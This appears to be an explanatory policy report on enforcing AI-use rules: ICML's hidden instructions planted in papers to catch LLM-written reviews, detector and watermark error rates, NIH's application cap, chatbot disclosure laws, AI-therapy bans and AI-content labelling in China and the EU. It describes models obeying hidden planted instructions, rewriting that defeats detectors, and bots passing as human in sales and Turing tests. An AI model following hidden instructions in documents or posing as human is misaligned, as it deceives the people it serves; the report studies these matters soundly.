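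To protect honest reviewers, the organisers used no general-purpose detector, and a person inspected every flagged review in case the reviewer was merely pointing out the hidden text. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review across the whole conference at 0.0001. The phrases show that a model's output got into a review, but not how much of the review it wrote. That was enough to enforce the organisers' total ban, but under NIH's rule an investigator would still have to decide whether the use was "substantial".

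Marks of this kind catch careless reviewers, since Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is easy to get around, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. In their trials, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The 795 reviews are therefore a minimum. They came only from reviewers under Policy A, so more than 1% of those reviewers' reviews broke the rule.

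NIH also forbids its reviewers to use AI and could borrow the method for them. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, which ICML drew on, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) got marks into as many as 89% of AI-generated reviews of NSF grant proposals. The method suits applicants much less well because the enforcer has to supply a document that the rule-breaker feeds to the model. Applicants start from their own notes and from public calls for proposals that anybody can inspect.

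Another AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), lets authors and reviewers use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. It rejects papers that make extensive use of AI without disclosing it. Its organisers point out that careless use often produces false claims and invented references, which can be checked the way a judge checks a cited case.

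### How detectors work

Without a planted mark, an agency must judge a text by its prose. Most commercial detectors are statistical classifiers, programs trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. They score each new text, usually between 0 and 1, and label it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more AI text go undetected.

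According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai rely on trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on "perplexity" and "burstiness". Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds each word given the words before it. For a text of N words it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word. If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Burstiness measures how much that surprise varies through the text. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity that varies little suggests AI writing, but plain human writing can show the same pattern.

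Watermarking AI text needs the developer's help. A language model chooses each word from several plausible candidates. Its developer can use a secret key to mark half the vocabulary as favoured, with a different half at each step, and nudge the model towards the favoured words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. A human text of 400 words would contain about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so a count of 260, six standard deviations higher, would almost never occur by chance. This is a much firmer basis for an accusation than a classifier's score. But the key works only on that developer's output, and thorough rewriting weakens the signal, so an agency whose applicants can use any tool on the market cannot depend on watermarks.

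A classifier's score is also easy to misread. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The instructor could take the figure as the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that resembles AI writing, but none of these is the probability that the student broke a rule.

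### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The better detectors now make few mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI used 495 pre-2022 passages by established writers, along with AI passages written either from a simple prompt or in imitation of a particular author. It ran the detector versions available in June 2026.

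| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 1–3%, depending on the model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI, default settings | Pangram | 0% | 0% simple prompt, 10% imitation |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% simple prompt, 11% imitation |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% simple prompt, 18% imitation |

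Originality.ai's miss rate of up to 37% was mostly due to the choice of threshold. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each type of text, the detector's miss rate fell below 5%. RoBERTa, a free detector, was useless at every threshold, flagging about 90% of the human passages even at the strictest.

Neither test included grant applications. The closest material was Epoch AI's scientific writing, where the three detectors missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. A detector with no false positives in 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, which would produce about 200 false accusations in a funding round of 33,640 applications, the size of NIH's for May 2026.

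Editing makes detectors more likely to flag human text as AI-written. It also makes AI text harder to detect, whether the rewriting is done by hand or with software, though results vary with the tools and the date. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all the passages they had rewritten with one program. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of Pangram and GPTZero on passages rewritten with a different program, and both detectors missed more than 96%.

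The opposite error, flagging permitted use, matters more for NIH, which allows polishing. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After polishing, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so some institutions would count the result as a rewrite. But in *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), where the edits were extremely minor, Pangram flagged 43% of the samples and GPTZero 65%.

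In a sense these flags are correct, since a model did change the wording. But the detector cannot determine whose ideas and analysis the text contains, which is what NIH's rule is about. The rule's clause on sections makes this worse, because to find a single AI-written section in a human application, an agency would have to act on the "mixed" verdicts that Pangram and GPTZero sometimes give. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very few false positives when only plain "AI" verdicts counted. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised Pangram's false positive rate a great deal and GPTZero's only slightly, but GPTZero's rose about tenfold when less confident verdicts also counted.

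### Non-native writers

Much of the public distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment, which its lead author also describes in a thesis, Liang (2025), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, their average false positive rate was 61%, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors were penalising a limited vocabulary. Schnell recounts that having an AI tool revise the TOEFL essays cut the rate to about 12%, so the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human-written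 after AI had edited them.

The 61% figure comes from the detectors of 2023, and Schnell cautions that it may not hold for current ones. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied to the original finding that its own product treated the two groups differently only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Current false positive rates on untouched human text are far lower, but the large tests of 2025 and 2026 did not report results for non-native writers separately. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) compared GPTZero with two weaker tools and still found that errors on scholarly abstracts fell disproportionately on non-native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) raises the possibility that subject matter, a discipline's conventions and personal habit explain some of the gap.

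Polishing text with AI may now be the larger source of unfairness. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, report that detectors marked 75% to 85% of letters to a dermatology journal as AI-generated after a model had improved their readability, whatever the authors' language background. Scientists writing in a second language would still be flagged more often, because they have the most reason to polish their writing.

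### From error rates to wrong accusations

Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, a large share of its accusations can be wrong if few people broke the rule. For example, if a detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the share of wrong accusations among 1,000 applications still depends on how many were written with AI.

| Applicants who used AI | AI text caught | Human text flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
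|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 95 | 9 | about 9% |
| 10 (1%) | 9.5 | 9.9 | about half |

The detector is the same in both rows. The share of flags that are wrong is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp], where p is the share of applicants who used AI, s is the share of AI text that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, which the best products seem to reach on untouched human writing, the share of wrong flags in the second row falls from half to about 9%.

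This calculation overstates how well the detector identifies rule-breaking, because it divides applicants into those who used AI and those who did not, and NIH's rule allows some use. Suppose instead that AI substantially developed 50 of the 1,000 applications, that 300 applicants only had it polish their own text, and that 650 did not use it. If the detector flags 40% of the polished applications, near the bottom of the range that Karr and colleagues found, it will flag about 48 real breaches, 120 polished applications and 6 or 7 written without AI. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would fall on applicants who had followed the rule. The numbers of applicants are invented, but the result would change little as long as polishing is much more common than wholesale drafting.

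Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide how many false positives it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then set each detector's threshold to stay below that limit. They found that Pangram could meet such a limit and still catch almost all AI text. They also expected a cautious threshold to spare writers who had only had help with grammar, but later results give little support to this. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of polished recent abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

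An official who receives a flag needs other evidence, which the text rarely provides. At ICML the person checking could see the planted phrases, but a classifier gives only a score. Karr and colleagues recommend treating the score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. That would be practical for NIH after an award, when there are few cases and much money at stake, but much harder for tens of thousands of applications at submission.

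### A cap that needs no detector

The limit of six applications avoids these problems because NIH only has to count submissions, and nobody has to prove how a researcher wrote them. Investigators can track their own totals in NIH's online system. The rule is technology-neutral, although NIH adopted it because of AI.

The cap burdens researchers who have done nothing wrong, including those in productive laboratories that have never used AI. Minding the Campus' *NIH's New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses* (2025) quotes, with little sympathy, complaints in the journal *Science* that the cap would "squash collaborations like bugs". The worry is reasonable, since an application with several principal investigators counts toward each one's limit of six. However, University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains that the cap excludes other roles, such as co-investigator, and most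 training and conference grants. A group can therefore spread its applications among its senior members. A researcher who reaches the limit must wait for the next year's rounds, a much lighter burden than a mistaken misconduct inquiry.

The cap does not protect originality, because a researcher can still submit six applications written entirely by AI. It also has not stopped the number of applications from growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round, and by September the agency had more than 35,000 for January 2027, with the deadlines for small-business grants still to come. Both rounds fell under the cap. NIH does not give a cause, and AI is only one possibility, along with competition for money and the disruption that followed a lapse in government funding in late 2025.

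A limit on each person could never have held back the total number of applications by much. Only 1.3% of applicants sent more than six applications in 2024. If each of them had sent ten, a limit of six would have removed about five applications for every hundred applicants. The cap stops one investigator from sending 40, but it doesn't stop thousands of others from sending three instead of two if AI makes that easier. NIH has responded by rationing its reviewers' time. In most review meetings for the January 2027 round, committees will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, down from about half.

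## Chatbot laws: disclosure that a bot is a bot, and bans on AI therapy

Bot-labelling laws require whoever runs a chatbot to tell the people it talks to that it is a bot, which the operator always knows. A regulator can check for a breach by opening the chat window and asking, with no need for a detector. An agency that suspects AI wrote an application, by contrast, has to infer it from the prose. California passed the first American bot-labelling law, SB 1001, in September 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared.

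### The 2018 law, element by element

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it illegal to use a bot to talk to someone in California online while meaning to hide that it is a machine. The ban applies only when the purpose is to knowingly deceive the other person about "the content of the communication" in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable.

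Under California's bot law, an online account is a bot if it runs automatically and a person is behind almost nothing that it does or posts. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. A campaign worker who has ChatGPT draft replies, picks the best ones and posts them herself is probably not running a bot, even if she wrote little of the text. "Online" means public-facing websites and apps, so the law does not cover an ordinary telephone call, even one answered by a synthetic voice.

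The law requires intent to deceive people about both whether they are talking to a bot and the content of what it tells them. Suppose a ticket seller sets up a chatbot to introduce itself as Emma and tell a customer that only two seats remain when there are two hundred. The seller has broken the law. If Emma gives the right price and the right number of seats, the only falsehood is her name, and it is doubtful that the customer has been deceived about the content. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, write that the sales clause has generally been taken to cover any customer-service bot. Following that reading is sensible for a company, since a notice is easy to add, but a court that gave effect to every word of the statute could well disagree.

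Election bots raise the same difficulty. An automated account that poses as a nurse in Fresno and falsely claims a ballot measure would close her hospital clearly breaks the law. An account that makes honest arguments for the measure under a false name is a weaker case. One that stirs up anger about immigration two years before anyone votes may not count as an attempt to influence "a vote in an election".

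A bot that befriends lonely people while claiming to be a woman in Ohio does not violate California's SB 1001 unless it tries to sell them something. In 2024, WIRED tested a calling product from Bland AI by having it play a dermatology office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) recounts that the bot promised that the fictional patient, Jessica, would not know she was talking to an AI. SB 1001 would not have applied even to a real patient, because the call was not online and the bot was not selling anything.

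Whoever uses the bot is liable, whether a person, a company or a government body. A firm that builds chatbots and sells them to others has no duties under the law unless it runs one itself. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), the bill's first version would also have required online platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, respond quickly to the reports and send the Attorney General regular figures. Legislators removed all of this, and the final text imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers, the companies best placed to find offenders. Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024, while a voter or a district attorney sees only one account at a time.

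### No penalty, and little sign of enforcement

SB 1001 also does not specify a penalty, as ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019) pointed out before the law took effect. Menaldo (2019), in *I Am Robot*, found no private right to sue, but thought people might be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws and requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. A customer who bought something because of Emma might qualify, but a voter who believed the nurse would not.

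No prosecutor appears to have brought a public case under SB 1001 since July 2019. The two deceptions are hard to prove, no agency is assigned to look for them, and the people most likely to complain have nothing to gain.

People who feel tricked by a bot have turned to other laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action* (2025) describes a suit by Taylor, who gave her order and payment details to an AI system that she thought was a Domino's employee. She sued the company that supplied the system, ConverseNow, under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping statute. The court let the case proceed because she had plausibly alleged that ConverseNow used callers' data to improve its own services. Her claim would have been much weaker if ConverseNow had used the recordings only to take orders for Domino's, even though she would still have mistaken the bot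 for a person.

AB 410, a 2025 bill, was meant to fix SB 1001. It covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human and that operated without human oversight, whatever its purpose. The person using the bot would have had to make sure it identified itself at the start, answered truthfully when asked and did not mislead anyone about what it was. Prosecutors from the Attorney General down to city attorneys could have sought civil penalties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that so broad a duty would violate the First Amendment. A legislative committee found that debatable, since the bill did not restrict what else a bot could talk about. The Assembly passed AB 410, but a Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). The main section of SB 1001 has not changed since 2018.

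### From the person running the bot to the company offering it

Most later laws do not require proof of an intent to deceive. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asked, and required members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose it at the outset. The legislature narrowed both duties in 2025. A customer must now make a clear and unambiguous request, and licensed professionals must disclose AI use unprompted only in high-risk exchanges, such as those that collect health details to give personal advice. A duty to answer truthfully does not help customers who never think to ask, and fewer will think to ask as chatbots improve.

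Maine's 2025 law bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells them otherwise. This applies even if the consumer never asks. Because the test is whether a reasonable consumer could be misled, the state does not have to show that the business intended to mislead anyone.

The laws on companion chatbots moved the duty again, to the company that offers the product. A law that bound whoever "uses" the bot would make little sense, because the only human in the conversation is the person typing. California's 2025 law, SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and SB 243 in January 2026.

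Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the state companion bot laws passed by September 2026 in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require a notice that the user is talking to an AI system, and all require the company to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while the others mostly require human-like features and a continuing relationship. All the laws except Hawaii's exempt bots that serve business purposes or narrow functions.

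Companies are trying to influence these definitions. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology firms are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of the firms' key products. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

The newest laws require more than a notice. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, which adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, SB 1119 is the only American law that requires chatbot companies to assess the risks to children and undergo independent safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue. WilmerHale's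 *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to public officials.

A year earlier Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that he thought its restrictions were too broad. Connecticut has since enacted a similar law, which bars companies from offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of the harmful interactions the law lists. To comply, a company has to know what its model might do, so the law comes close to requiring developers to test their models.

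California returned to sales and service bots with AB 1609, also signed in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a bot if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law covers telephone service as well as websites, so it closes two gaps in SB 1001, the 2018 law, for large companies. A customer who asks for a person must get one within 15 minutes, or an appointment, if the company can arrange this with a good-faith effort. AB 1609 takes effect in January 2027 and SB 1119 in July, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). Smaller firms, which would include most franchisees with a few pizza shops, remain under SB 1001.

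The European Union puts the duty on the provider. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A bank that buys a chatbot and runs it under the maker's name has no duty under Article 50(1), because the notice should already be part of the product. This is efficient, since one design decision covers every bank's customers, but it works less well if a deployer can switch the notice off or instruct the bot to pose as a human.

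| Law | Who must disclose | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | Person using the bot | To avoid liability for deception over a sale or vote | None specified |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | Business or licensed professional | On clear request, or at the start of high-risk professional exchanges | Fines from the state's consumer agency |
| Maine (2025) | Business dealing with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | Treated as an unfair trade practice |
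| New York companion law (2025) | Company offering the companion | At the start and at least every three hours | Attorney General, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Company offering the companion | If a reasonable person would be misled | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 a violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | Unless it is obvious | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
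| California AB 1609 (2026) | Business with revenue over $500 million | If a reasonable person would be misled | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

### What people notice, and what a label changes

All these laws assume that people cannot tell for themselves whether they are talking to a bot. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when they had not. The difference came from a few lines of instructions, which the deployer usually writes, so there is good reason to keep some duty on deployers even where the law mainly binds providers.

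People care whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) quotes a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, but a field experiment also found that people respond worse to a bot when they know it is one. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial-services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%, and customers were curt and thought the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

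The size of that effect explains why companies would rather not disclose. Whether the fines are large enough to change that depends on how courts count violations. A $5,000 penalty is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue if one undisclosed chatbot is one violation, but ruinous if each misled customer counts separately. The experiment used highly scripted calls that predate modern language models, and the drop was smaller for customers with experience of AI, so a label may well reduce sales less today. Revealing the bot later in the call also made the drop smaller, so it matters whether a statute requires disclosure at the start.

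Labels seem to have less effect on how persuasive political arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The study tested single messages, and a long conversation with a bot that seems friendly might give different results.

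The two findings are compatible. Somebody buying over the phone relies on the seller's knowledge and goodwill, so it matters who the seller is, but a reader can weigh an argument without knowing who made it. This evidence supports SB 1001's coverage of sales more than its coverage of votes. But the experiment did not test another reason to label political bots. Five hundred accounts that all oppose a ballot measure look like a movement, and labels would show voters that a program runs them.

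A label adds the least on companion apps, because nearly all their users know they are talking to a bot. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A reminder every three hours gives such users no new information. This is probably why the companion laws have added crisis protocols and time limits, and why some states have gone beyond disclosure when a chatbot offers therapy.

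### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois passed the strictest early law in August 2025. No person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban applies even if a bot discloses that it is an AI.

Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. If the tool records or transcribes a session, the client must first consent in writing. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. After a hearing, the state's licensing department can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

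Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, limits advertising within the conversation and restricts the sale of users' health information. Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as other states with laws on therapy bots.

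California came close to joining Illinois with SB 903, which would have banned offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot is a therapist. It would also have required licensed professionals to review and approve AI's work in therapeutic decisions and triage. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said in a press release from his office that AI is a tool for professionals that "cannot be the professional itself". According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. A narrower rule is still in force in California. It forbids AI products from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care.

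The first visible effects of the Illinois law came from app makers' responses to it, not from fines. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others were changing nothing until the law became clearer. Regulators can easily identify an app that advertises itself as therapy by reading its app store page. But its maker can usually comply by rewriting that page to call the product a self-care companion, without changing the conversations.

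The bans may also keep out products that help. In a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), published in *NEJM AI*, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or went on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half on average among the users with depression, much more than in the waiting group. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in. Some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all, which a waiting list doesn't control for. But even if further trials confirmed the result, a company offering such a product directly to the public in Illinois would need a licensed professional to conduct the therapy.

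### Why general chatbots mostly escape

Much of the emotional support people get from AI comes from products not sold as therapy. McBain and colleagues (2025), writing in *JAMA Network Open*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13%, equivalent to about 5.4 million young people, had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Among those aged 18 to 21, the figure was 22%. Over 90% of those who had asked for advice thought it was helpful, though people in distress are not always good judges of advice.

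*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified only roughly 2% of messages from consumer accounts as being about relationships and personal reflection. But OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Therapy bans hardly affect general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, so a law against advertising or claiming to offer therapy does not apply to it. Illinois also bans providing therapy, which it defines broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health. Read literally, that could include a chatbot that talks someone through a panic attack. But the law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the maker of a general chatbot would surely rely on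 that exemption. Enforcement is also hard because users break no rule by asking for help, there is no professional whose licence the state could threaten, and regulators cannot see the conversations.

A company that builds a chatbot for depression, tests it and says what it is for takes on legal risk in Illinois, while a company whose general chatbot answers questions about depression probably does not. Some people who lose access to the specialised app will use a general chatbot instead, but nobody has measured how many.

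Companion laws reach further into AI therapy because they depend on what a product can do, and a general chatbot that remembers its users may count as able to meet their social needs. The argument for covering it is stronger in the five states that cover any bot simulating human conversation, subject to the exemptions. If a chatbot is covered, the company must detect suicidal thinking and refer the user to help, whether or not anyone calls the conversation therapy. Connecticut goes furthest for children, because its list of harmful capabilities includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. To comply, a company would have to change the model, keep minors out or prove that it fits an exception, since changing its advertising would not be enough.

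## Labels on AI-generated images, video and text in China and the European Union

A chatbot company can inform all its users with a notice in the chat window, but a notice posted beside a picture or video is lost when someone copies the file to another site. Lawmakers have therefore turned to labels in or on the image, recording or text itself. Some are visible, and others are embedded in the file for software to read. China has the most detailed rules, and the European Union's began to apply in August 2026.

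### Who must label what in China

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. They require companies that offer generative AI services to add a visible label wherever an earlier regulation on synthetic media requires one, including for tools that imitate a person's voice or swap faces. The label may be a line at the start of a text, a spoken notice or sound signal in a recording, or a notice on a video's opening screen. Downloaded files must carry the label too.

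The services must also put an embedded label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in its header. The label records that the content is synthetic, along with the service's name or code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. A mandatory national standard, which Geopolitechs translated in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets out the methods for both kinds of label.

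App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials before listing it. People who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

Platforms have to check what users upload, and the wording of the notice depends on what they find.

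| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| An embedded label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No embedded label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the next site to receive the file can tell which platforms have carried it.

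Users, such as advertising studios, can ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the duty to label now falls on the user, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. This exception does not cover the embedded label. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) says the metadata is meant for tracing responsibility. A reference number combined with the logs could lead the authorities to the person who asked for the copy.

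### Enforcement in China in 2026

The measures leave penalties to existing laws. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of the country's AI rules intensified during the year, partly because of labelling. In February the main enforcer, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026).

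In March the CAC reported that six platforms, including Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) and Bilibili, had in one month labelled more than 600,000 short videos, removed over 37,000 and suspended over 3,400 accounts (MLex, *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown*, 2026). The campaign also covered staged marketing and invented dramas filmed without AI. Yicai Global (2026) reported that by May the CAC had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January and told 12 platforms to test and improve their labelling tools.

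In April the CAC also announced measures against three ByteDance AI services: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for chatting with virtual characters. China Daily reported that local authorities had summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the faults, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

The largest enforcement figures are the least informative about labelling because they come from a wider campaign against AI misuse, which began in April and targeted unregistered models and weak content filters as well as faulty labels. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) reports that the first phase removed more than 14,000 AI products and over six million items, and that Huawei's app store now has special checks on the registration and labelling of generative AI services. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI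 misuse* (2026) reports a further 5.61 million items in the second phase, which concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

None of these totals shows how many AI-made posts carry a label. According to Xinhua's April report, China produced more than two billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, or about 170 million a month. The 600,000 labels that six platforms added in a month equal less than 0.4% of that monthly total. The comparison is rough, because many clips never reach a platform and others already had labels, but the CAC publishes no figure that would allow a better one.

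Chinese police have pursued some people whose fakes caused alarm. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a man surnamed Ma who made a video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing while people fled. Police took criminal measures against him for fabricating the event and disrupting public order, which would have been an offence even if he had used ordinary special effects.

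### The European Union's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits labelling between the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Under Article 50(4), the deployer must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, and when text published to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated.

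The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the Commission's approach to it strict.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer. An agency that generates a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement is a deployer, but a client who commissions the advertisement and makes no decisions about the use of AI is not. An individual who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity is not a deployer either, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts is acting professionally and must disclose the deepfakes. Platforms that only host other people's content are also not deployers,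 and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels.

The European rule is therefore much narrower than China's once content reaches a platform. If a private citizen makes a fake video of a minister taking a bribe and posts it for fun, the AI Act requires nobody to put a visible label on it, although the generator's provider must have marked the file. National law may fill some of the gap, as may the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks.

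The disclosure duty is lighter for a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose that the deepfake exists, but in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film could do this in its credits.

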